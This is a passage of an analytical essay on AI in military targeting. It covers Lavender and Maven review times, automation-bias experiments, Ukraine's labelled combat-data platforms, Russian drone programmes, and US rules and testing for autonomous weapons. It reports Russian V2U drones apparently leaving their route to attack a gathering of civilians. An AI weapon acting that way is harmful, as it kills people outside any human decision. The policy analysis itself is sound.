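The pace slowed after the first day's 1,000 or more targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

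Much less is known about mistakes. The first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths, while the White House said every target was a legitimate military target. An out-of-date record, entered by a person long before the war, could explain why the school was targeted even if the software worked correctly. To assign blame, investigators would need to know how the building got on the list and what the person who approved it saw.

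The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence CSIS gives is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison would be better evidence of rigour if it included the number of wrong targets each cell approved.

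### How many minutes each target gets

The average time available to review each target is the total minutes all reviewers spend vetting in a day, divided by the number of targets that day. Israel said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*), or about 430 a day. If 100 of the target centre's 300 soldiers each vetted targets for eight hours a day, they would have had 48,000 minutes a day, or nearly two hours for each target attacked.

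Lavender's list included more people than were attacked, so a fairer calculation is how long the same 100 assumed reviewers would need to review all 37,000 names. The last column is a rough guess at what reviewers could do in each amount of time.

| Time per name | Total work | Days for 100 reviewers | What a reviewer might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 0.3 | Whether a voice is male |
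| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 2.3 | The score, a photo and the main reasons for it |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 23 | Some messages, and who now has the phone |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 231 | Separate sources for identity and role |

Spending half an hour on each name would have taken about three weeks, or more than seven months with only ten reviewers, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed staffing. It still suggests that the number of names alone didn't force reviewers to limit each check to 20 seconds. The officer who described the 20-second check said he did dozens a day. If that meant 50, the checks took him about 17 minutes a day. Another officer told Abraham that junior militants weren't worth the manpower and time, which sounds more like a policy than a shortage of either.

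Quick approval raises the question of whether an army has met its legal duty to verify targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't use time pressure it created itself as an excuse for skipping precautions.

Elliott did a similar calculation for lawyers. Israel announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. With ten lawyers on duty, as he assumed, each would have about 17 minutes per target, and he doubted that they could review targets properly at that rate. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in a comment on the article that not every file needs a lawyer and that well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves. He has a point, since targets can still be reviewed when there are too few lawyers. Some of the targets, such as known rocket launch sites, had probably also passed an earlier check.

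If a single 20-person cell had handled every strike on Iran, with each person working 12 hours a day, it would have had about 14 minutes of staff time per target on the first day and 42 minutes at the later average. That time would have had to cover finding the target, checking it and choosing the weapon. The real staff was almost certainly larger, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. With 2,000 people working the same hours, each first-day target would have had 24 hours of staff time. An army that uses software to cut its staff by a factor of 100 also removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

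### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

More review time helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the hurried checks came from fatigue, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite reason to doubt it).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems but occasionally missed one. Students with the aid caught 59% of the problems it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a medical review, pooled several studies of software that advises doctors and found a smaller effect. Wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely,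 so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a task closer to targeting. More than 500 people labelled briefly shown images as enemy or civilian, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. No real lives were at stake and participants had only a faint memory of each image, so trained analysts with a file in front of them might keep their original answer more often.

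People can also trust machines too little. In three experiments described in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002), nearly 275 students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. They tended to rely on themselves, and ignored good advice from a machine more readily than good advice from a person. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn found both too much and too little trust in an aircraft identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

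When a machine recommends killing someone, trusting it too little may do less harm than trusting it too much. In an invented example, a list has 1,000 names, 900 of them correct, and a reviewer judges each name independently and is right 70% of the time. In the last row of the table, the same reviewer defers to the machine in 60% of disagreements, roughly as people did in the robot experiments.

| Reviewer | Correct names approved | Wrong names approved | Share wrong |
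|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Judges independently | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Often gives way to the machine | 792 | 72 | 8.3% |

The independent reviewer is less accurate than the software, yet prevents 70 of the 100 wrong killings. The reviewer also leaves 270 real militants off the list, which an army short of targets may not accept. Automation bias removes most of the reviewer's effect, so the result is close to that of approving everything. The male-or-female check prevents even fewer wrong killings, because it can't reject any of the men whom the software marked by mistake.

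People also make such mistakes without a machine's recommendation, as the Vincennes crew did when they misread accurate data about an airliner. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee a better decision, even when that person has plenty of time.

### Whether a quick approval is a decision

Defenders of fast approval point out that people choose the threshold, the limit on civilian deaths and the moment to attack. A few seconds can also be enough if analysts have watched a rocket launch site for months, because the final approver may need only to confirm that nothing has changed. One officer Abraham interviewed preferred the machine's cold statistics to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

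The same officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Ben Daniel argues that when an army approves thousands of targets, spending seconds on each, a signature shows very little about who is being killed or why.

A good way to test an army's review process would be to add known errors to the target list and count how many the reviewers reject. If they approved the errors as readily as the other targets, their approval would be a formality, however long it took. According to Elliott, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposed targets, but he gives no rate. No rejection rate is public for Maven either.

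If the officers' accounts are right, Lavender came very close to coupling automatic classification to lethal action for junior militants, but only in deciding who was a target. If it marked a man by mistake, no later check was likely to catch the error. People still estimated the civilian deaths, chose the bomb and flew the aircraft, and any of them could have called off the strike, but none of those tasks involved checking whether the man was a militant.

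The evidence here supports Lindsay's claim about reliability. When the army reduced its rule from two pieces of supporting intelligence to one, and sometimes to none, it made mistakes more likely without changing the software. The evidence counts against the claim about permission, because the army relaxed its checks when its leaders wanted more targets, although neither its data nor its rules had improved. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked at a cabinet meeting about two days into the war why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Officers later felt the same pressure, and one told Abraham that on days when no one's score was high enough, they attacked at a lower threshold.

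## Collecting, labelling and updating the data

One officer said that the people who trained Lavender had included civil defence workers among their examples. An error like that enters a classifier while people are collecting and labelling the data, before anyone chooses a threshold. Preventing it takes an organisation that can record sensor data, label the objects in it, check the labels, decide which developers may use them, and get corrections to the weapons.

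Ukraine has built the best-documented system for collecting, labelling and updating data for target classifiers, nearly all of it since the full-scale invasion in 2022. Its best-known part is Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies train and test classifiers on data from the war.

### Ukraine's two data platforms

The Dataroom opened on 20 January 2026, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026) reported. Two ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence institute set it up with Palantir, which supplies the software, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers must pass a security check to get access.

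The Dataroom started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, particularly Shahed attack drones. Russia's mass drone raids made these targets urgent. They were also a sensible place to start because Shaheds are uncrewed and Russia sends so many that soldiers can keep collecting new images.

Hubina (2026), in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, reported that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom by 11 June. The data by then covered different weather, times of day and types of sensor, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry said that real data significantly improved accuracy but published no figures.

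Ukraine's larger collection is on a separate platform, Avengers Labs. The team behind it also develops DELTA, the military's shared digital map of the battlefield. On 12 March, Defence Minister Fedorov announced that allies could train their models on millions of annotated images. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*, he was describing a platform at this team's innovation centre, not the Dataroom. By August, the platform held 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

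Ukraine now plans to merge the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs platforms to create AI models. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (27 November 2026) reports that the Dataroom has more than 130 companies and 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets.

### Who labels the images and who checks them

Avengers began as a group of volunteers. According to CSIS, in 2022 they collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to recognise passing Russian vehicles. They later joined the defence ministry and turned to drone footage, which was far more plentiful and varied. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones fly each day, recording many terabytes of video.

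Raw video is of little use for training until somebody has marked what it shows. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling, cleaning and training were always the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and that good labels mattered far more than a good model. If a frame takes 30 seconds to label, 5 million frames take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to use half a million hours of drone footage from the war. At that rate, labelling one frame for every second of the footage would take 7,500 people a year, so companies have to choose a small part of it or let software do most of the labelling.

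The ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. People working separately tend to label the same things differently. One may mark a burnt-out tank as a tank while another ignores it, and a model trained on both sets of labels gets contradictory examples. The Avengers team therefore wrote common standards, which also cover image resolution, season and the information stored with each picture.

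The team checks the resulting models on a second set of images that developers don't train on. For one Russian tank, this set includes pictures of it in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. A model that has merely memorised its training pictures should do badly on these.

The ministry says that software trained on this data detects 70% of enemy targets in live drone video, from more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry hasn't published how often the software marks something that isn't a target, and without that figure nobody can work out how far to trust a mark. The 70% is also hard to interpret, because the total would leave out any target that both the software and the analysts missed, such as a well-hidden gun.

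### Access without possession

Companies need a licence to use Avengers Labs. Their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the companies must not do business there or be under sanctions. Foreign partners can train models on the platform but can't take the images away. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Britain has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, and Denmark has also begun working with it.

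Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that these controls also serve to keep allies on good terms with Kyiv, because an ally who needs fresh data has to come back for it, whereas one who took a copy would have little reason to return.

Secrecy makes the data less useful. If it is released a month late, a model is at least a month behind conditions at the front when its training begins. Companies that can't take the images away also depend heavily on the ministry's labellers to notice mistakes.

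### Why developers train small models

Ukrainian developers mostly train small neural networks for narrow tasks instead of one large network that recognises everything, partly because of cost. A drone that will explode on its first successful flight has to use a cheap chip, which must process perhaps 30 frames a second. A small network needs less computation for each frame.

According to CSIS, small networks have also been more accurate, especially on small objects in poor-quality footage. A manufacturer can ask for only the images that match its drone's camera and usual flying height. A Ukrainian specialist quoted by the think tank CEPA says a company building an interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shahed drones from different angles and none of tanks or trenches.

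Developers can use such small datasets partly because they start from free, general-purpose vision models. These models have learned to pick out edges, shapes and common objects from huge collections of civilian pictures, so a few thousand military images may be enough to adapt them, which makes retraining quick and cheap.

But a narrow model can fail when used outside its task. A network trained only on pictures of Shaheds and empty sky has not learned to distinguish a light aeroplane from a Shahed. Its developer has to add pictures of aeroplanes, birds and Ukrainian drones as examples of what not to attack. One programme has more than 1,000 models, so somebody also has to keep track of which model is on each drone and which season, camera and target it was built for.

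### How quickly the data goes out of date

The Avengers team's first models lost much of their value within months, though the software hadn't changed. Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their columns stopped driving past the road cameras, and the fighting moved to places that analysts could see only from drones.

Equipment also changes. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank. Some of these additions are meant to stop drones rather than fool software, but they still change how the vehicle looks.

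Suppose a classifier finds 90% of ordinary tanks but only 50% of tanks with cages, and each week another 5% of the enemy's tanks get a cage. After four weeks a fifth of them have one, and the classifier finds 82% overall. Retraining it at that point, with enough pictures of caged tanks, can bring the rate back to about 90%. If the army updates it only once a year, the rate falls to 50% after 20 weeks and stays there for the other 32.

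Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, can be updated quickly. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates every station remotely. This is easier for Zvook because its stations stay in place and have a connection. A drone that has been in a crate for three months still has its factory software unless somebody updates it, so a correction can take much longer to reach the weapons than the model takes to retrain.

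Ordinary procurement is slower. A ministry writes a requirement, companies compete, testers approve one version, and the forces may use it for years. Two years after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army was still preparing to test its revised system. Some of that time is needed for testing, because every retrained classifier is in effect a new one, with errors that nobody has seen yet. An army that updates weekly has only days to find them. For example, if Russian tanks have cages and the classifier learns to associate cages with the enemy, it may start flagging an aid worker's van that has one too.

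### Russia's route

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how Russia has approached the problem through state plans, civilian technology and quick trials in combat. A 2024 presidential decree made drones and AI national priorities. The government's targets for 2030 include 15,500 new AI graduates a year and almost 14 times the computing capacity Russia had when it set them. The plans have brought funding, training and a large industry, but Bondar's case studies suggest that official backing poorly predicts what works at the front.

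Kronshtadt, a drone maker that depended on state contracts, developed a product called Mushtra-E that sounds much like Ukraine's system. It collects a unit's own drone footage, checks it, retrains the recognition software and sends the new version back to the drones. But Kronshtadt never got advanced drones into combat in large numbers, and retraining software is of little value to a force with few drones in the air to supply footage. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

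ZALA, which makes the Lancet, had a better source of data. It also sells drones that use software called IRRA to inspect pipelines and look for fires. A Lancet operator mentioned an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach, and Bondar concludes that the civilian and military drones share software, but her evidence is largely the similarity of the names. She is more persuasive when she argues that companies with civilian customers fly more, see more varied scenes and can correct their software between wars. A network can't learn what a Ukrainian howitzer looks like from pipeline footage, so ZALA must have got its military examples elsewhere.

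The Molniya was first built in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production only after it had proved effective in combat. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, compared with 400 Lancets. The Molniya's basic guidance follows a moving, high-contrast object that an operator has picked, without identifying it. It therefore needs hardly any labelled data, and Russia could mass-produce it without building anything like the Dataroom. The version that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026 reportedly had a list of objects to recognise, which suggests that its developers have since begun to need labelled data.

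The V2U is the most troubling case, because combat seems to have replaced testing. Bondar cites a report that in May 2025 seven of these drones left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Observers could see how the drones flew but not what their software had detected, so the report's explanation for the attack is an inference. Bondar thinks Russia has kept revising how it uses the V2U despite civilian casualties. Drones that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had none. Removing the modem protects the drone from jamming, but it also means the developers don't get video.

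Much of Russia's feedback instead passes from person to person. Volunteer drone schools put engineers in contact with soldiers, and instructors from Rubicon, the unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews, also fight at the front and spread new methods from sector to sector. This works well for tactics but is less suited to correcting a neural network, which needs thousands of consistently labelled pictures. Analysts who spoke to Euromaidan Press thought Russia was behind Ukraine in organising its data, partly because it had relied on Western servers and lacked its own cloud storage.

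### What a peacetime military can do without

Armed forces at peace have few pictures of an enemy trying to hide from them. They also waste much of the data their sensors produce. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, and quote a Navy technology chief as saying that the fleet captures only "minuscule percentages" of it. The Navy has excellent sensors but has not organised the storage and labelling of their data.

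A British company can use Ukraine's data to train a drone to recognise Russian artillery, but the data is much less useful for recognising warships in the Pacific. Simulation can fill other gaps.

| What the classifier must learn | Combat footage | Peacetime recording | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current enemy equipment | Plentiful | Rare | As accurate as the intelligence behind it |
| Ordinary civilian traffic | Patchy near the front | Plentiful | Often too tidy |
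| Unusual angles and weather | Whatever happened to occur | Slow to collect | Cheap |
| New enemy tricks | Available after the first encounter | Absent | Only those somebody thought of |

Steckler and Winter-Levy think synthetic data cannot yet replace real data, though it is improving rapidly. The Dutch experiment with artificial camouflage, which recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, supports both points. Simulation is best at producing variations of things people have already seen. Someone must first see a new cage, but once it has appeared in a few photographs, software can show it on many vehicles, from every side and in snow.

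In peacetime, a military can record as many harmless objects as it likes. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 vehicle in 2,000, testers need to run it on about 6,000 varied civilian vehicles without a false alarm. They could record that many on a few busy roads in a day. A military that did this before a war would know much more about its classifier's most dangerous error, mistaking civilian vehicles for targets, than one that had collected only pictures of tanks.

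### What strike footage leaves out

According to Resilience Media (2026), Ukraine recorded 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, of which 240,000 killed or wounded enemy personnel. This archive is very large, but it consists of hits. Most missions by small piloted drones have failed, and a drone that loses its link often sends back no picture of the failure.

Video of a hit on a van does not show who was in it. If pilots misidentified the target in 1% of the 820,000 strikes in the archive, it would contain 8,200 wrong examples, all recorded as successes. Units have little reason to look for these errors. Ukraine gives units points for strikes they document on video, and they can exchange the points for more drones, but a soldier gains nothing by reporting that an earlier strike probably hit a civilian vehicle.

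Testing can miss such errors. Suppose testers have 1,000 images labelled according to what pilots believed, and 50 of the labels are wrong. A classifier that reproduces all the labels, including the wrong ones, scores 100%, while one that identifies every object correctly scores 95%. Keeping the test images separate from the training images doesn't help if the labels for both came from the same pilots.

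Strike records also omit the attacks that pilots abandon. A pilot who sees a child beside a lorry and turns away has made the kind of judgement that a classifier lacks, but the record doesn't include it. To capture this information, an army would have to save the footage of abandoned attacks, along with the pilot's reason. It could also pick past strikes at random and check them against later drone flights, evidence from captured ground or other intelligence. This matters much less for Shaheds, since few harmless objects look like one and the wreckage usually shows what was hit.

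### Does Ukraine confirm Lindsay's argument?

Ukraine's experience supports Lindsay's view that usable data depends on institutions. The drones supplied video from the start, but it became a training set only after people agreed on labelling standards, found labellers, set up a separate test and wrote rules for access. Russia fights the same war with similar drones but has apparently organised its data less well, so combat alone doesn't produce such a system.

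Lindsay's claim that war makes good data scarce looks weaker. The war gave Ukraine volunteers, money, urgency and daily views of enemy equipment, and jamming gave companies a reason to want the result. Lindsay could fairly reply that Ukraine built all this in a cooperative setting behind the front, with functioning ministries, an American software company and cloud servers abroad. But this means a country at war can have the conditions he associates with peaceful commerce, if it has foreign support and a working government. The shortage is narrower than he suggests. Ukraine has plenty of data on what Russian equipment looks like but, as far as outsiders can tell, little on how often its own side was wrong.

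The timing suggests that armies don't wait until their data is in order before permitting automatic fire. The reported test near Bakhmut took place about a year and a half before the Dataroom opened, although the Avengers team had already been labelling images for two years. Since then, the data may have begun to improve as permission widened. In June 2026 the ministry said that new interceptors were already destroying Shaheds autonomously, and that one company could automate 95% of the process. It didn't say whether the remaining 5% included a person's decision to attack. In August it listed two common uses for models trained on Avengers data. One was last-stage guidance, and the other was a drone that enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If acting means attacking, the second use links automatic classification to automatic lethal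 action, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance a month later that a human makes the decision to strike.

Ukraine could fairly easily test whether the shared data has made weapons more reliable. It could take one model trained on that data and another trained only on data a company had collected itself, run both on the same independently checked images, and publish how often each mistook something harmless for a target.

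## Authorisation, testing and legal review

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out a procedure for deciding whether American soldiers may have a weapon that picks its own targets. It also contains the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a company offers the US Army the weapon from the earlier road example, which fires by itself on anything its classifier labels an enemy armoured vehicle.

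### Two approvals by senior officials

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development, which starts at about the time engineers finish the preliminary design. Before the Army can field the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A working group that includes lawyers and testing specialists advises the officials both times.

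| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Risk of wrong attacks | The targeting logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Limits and corrections | The weapon will stop or ask if it can't finish within the intended time and area | Engineers can reprogram it quickly, and someone monitors changes in its surroundings and data |
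| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

This wording gives the reviewers a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and adds that human judgment over force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. The reviewers could therefore approve the road weapon even if nobody decided on individual shots, as long as people had properly decided where, when and why to use it.

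The directive also sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explains that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The firing threshold is based on the same reasoning. The procedure specifies who decides how bad a wrong shot would be and leaves that judgement to them.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

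The road weapon might need neither approval if the Army used it only to defend a base. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks on a crewed ship or vehicle or a staffed base. A gun like the Phalanx fits well. The road weapon fits less clearly because the tanks it attacks have crews inside, though a crewed tank presumably still counts as equipment. The exempt weapon doesn't have to be at the base it defends, so whether the road weapon qualifies also depends heavily on how far "local defense" can extend.

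A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The case for automatic fire is weaker for these weapons because the Army would at worst lose a machine by holding fire. Since a correct shot gains less, the firing threshold should be higher.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior approval, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon's guidance is supposed to require developers to document why the exemption applies. A commander who wants to move an exempt weapon from the base to the open road must get senior approval first.

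The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires notice to the defence committees within 30 days of changes to the directive, and a yearly report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA's summary, the newest requirement, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is to notify Congress of waivers.

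It is hard to know how strict the reviewers are. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that apparently no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, which the Pentagon introduced in 2012. Either nobody had proposed a lethal weapon autonomous enough to need it, or any such weapon had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

### Faster fielding and fewer testers

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a period that ended on 3 September 2026. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide, though officials may have revised it without publishing the changes. According to Small Wars Journal, the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

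The Pentagon had already changed its priorities without amending the directive. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, issued under the Pentagon's secondary name (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him describing such barriers as "operational risks".

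The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements, although Hegseth does not mention the directive in his memo. It is unclear whether Congress would be told of such a waiver, because the new reporting duty covers waivers issued under the directive itself. There is no public evidence that the board has waived any part of the senior review.

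Hegseth's argument for speed has some merit. A classifier can lose much of its value within months, as Ukraine's first models did, and soldiers who use a weapon every day find faults that testers miss. The memo also orders military departments to catalogue their data and justify any refusal to share it, which could help the US stop wasting the sensor data it collects. But feedback from the field reveals some errors much better than others, because soldiers notice when a drone misses a tank but often cannot tell when it has hit the wrong van.

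Far fewer independent testers are now available to look for such errors. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included failed tests of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

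GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. When the office stopped work on a support contract, its staff also had trouble for about two months getting test data.

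Sources disagree about how many weapons programmes the office still oversees. Critical lawmakers, in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), say the audit showed a fall from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense reports that 173 was the earlier total and that the office removed 90 of those. The letter is closer to GAO's own summary, which gives 173 as the number the reduced staff had to cover. If that is right, there are now about six programmes for each civilian post, up from two or three, though military staff do some of the work.

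New weapons often take a faster acquisition route, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing on every route, but when the office is not involved, the service that wants the weapon also judges the tests. The public can check less as well, because the office has removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

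Demand for approvals will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by October 2027. If the Pentagon fields more weapons with automatic fire after cutting the staff who check them, that will count against the version of Lindsay's claim that concerns permission. It would suggest instead that the Pentagon is automating because it fears falling behind. There is no public count yet of the autonomous weapons that officials have approved since the cuts.

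### Why rare errors are costly to rule out

On the open road, the weapon could mistake no more than about 1 in 2,000 harmless vehicles for targets if 95% of its shots were to be correct. Testers can check this by sending harmless vehicles past it and counting the mistakes. If the true error rate is r, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

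(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is very close to r = 3/n when n is large. After 6,000 clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need about 9,500 trials to reach the same conclusion, and after two mistakes they need about 12,600.

A weapon that meets the requirement can still fail such a test. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a one in four chance of making at least one mistake in 6,000 trials. To be reasonably sure of passing, a developer has to build a classifier far more accurate than required or pay for a longer test.

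Rules about where the weapon may fire change these numbers greatly. In each row of the table, the classifier detects 95% of targets and 95% of shots must be correct.

| Where the weapon is used | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Road with checkpoints and a curfew | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Road closed to civilians, half the traffic hostile | 1 in 20 | 60 |

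Closing the road reduces the required testing by a factor of 100, provided the closure works. This strongly supports Lindsay's view of reliability, because an army with good control of the area can trust a classifier on much less evidence. However, an approval based on the last row no longer holds once somebody moves the weapon to an open road.

The trials must be independent. If testers take 6,000 frames from 60 videos, and the classifier gets all the frames in each video either right or wrong together, they have only 60 independent trials. If the classifier makes no errors, the test shows only that its error rate is below about 5%. The trials must also represent the places where soldiers will use the weapon. Shaya's radar classifier did well on familiar scenes and badly on unfamiliar ones, so testing it on thousands more pictures of familiar scenes would have given a more precise error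 rate for those scenes but not shown how often it failed elsewhere.

Recorded images make a large sample affordable, but they test only the classifier, not the whole weapon. Images could not have revealed that a Patriot officer might ready the launchers without realising that his batteries were in automatic mode. Trials with real crews and aircraft are far more expensive. Patriot units shot down about 1 in 20,000 friendly flights in 2003. To rule out a rate that high beforehand, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake, which is roughly six weeks of flights at the wartime rate.

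Engineers can partly make up for small samples by understanding how a weapon works. If a gun ignores everything below a certain speed, a few trials and an inspection of the code may be enough to establish that it will ignore a fishing boat. A neural network has no such rule to inspect, so engineers have to rely much more on the trials.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The 6,000 trials tested only one version of the software. If developers retrain the classifier to recognise tanks with cages on top, it will probably label most vehicles as before, but nobody can be sure which ones it will label differently.

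Directive 3000.09 requires new senior approval for an update if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the approval. Adding lorries to the target list would presumably require new approval, but retraining the classifier on images of tanks fitted with cages might not, even though it could change the error rate more than intended. Smaller changes still require tests, automated where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features work as well as before.

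Running the new version on the 6,000 stored images takes very little time, but the result means less with each repetition. Once developers have seen which images caused mistakes, they can correct those mistakes without improving the classifier in general. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A version with an error rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test. If a company submits 14 such versions, the odds are about even that at least one will pass.

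A better method is to run the old and new versions of the classifier on fresh images and have people look at every vehicle that the two label differently. This shows directly what the update changed, and it is a small job if the versions disagree on only 12 vehicles out of 6,000. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so testers still need to run new trials from time to time.

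In his memo, Hegseth calls for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He mainly had general-purpose models in mind, which are more likely to help plan strikes than to steer a missile. Updating the road weapon on the same schedule would require 200 independent trials a day, not counting the time needed to study the results. Refusing to update has risks too, since the old classifier may no longer recognise the enemy's tanks and may mistake new kinds of civilian vehicle for them.

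### Legal review, in the United States and Australia

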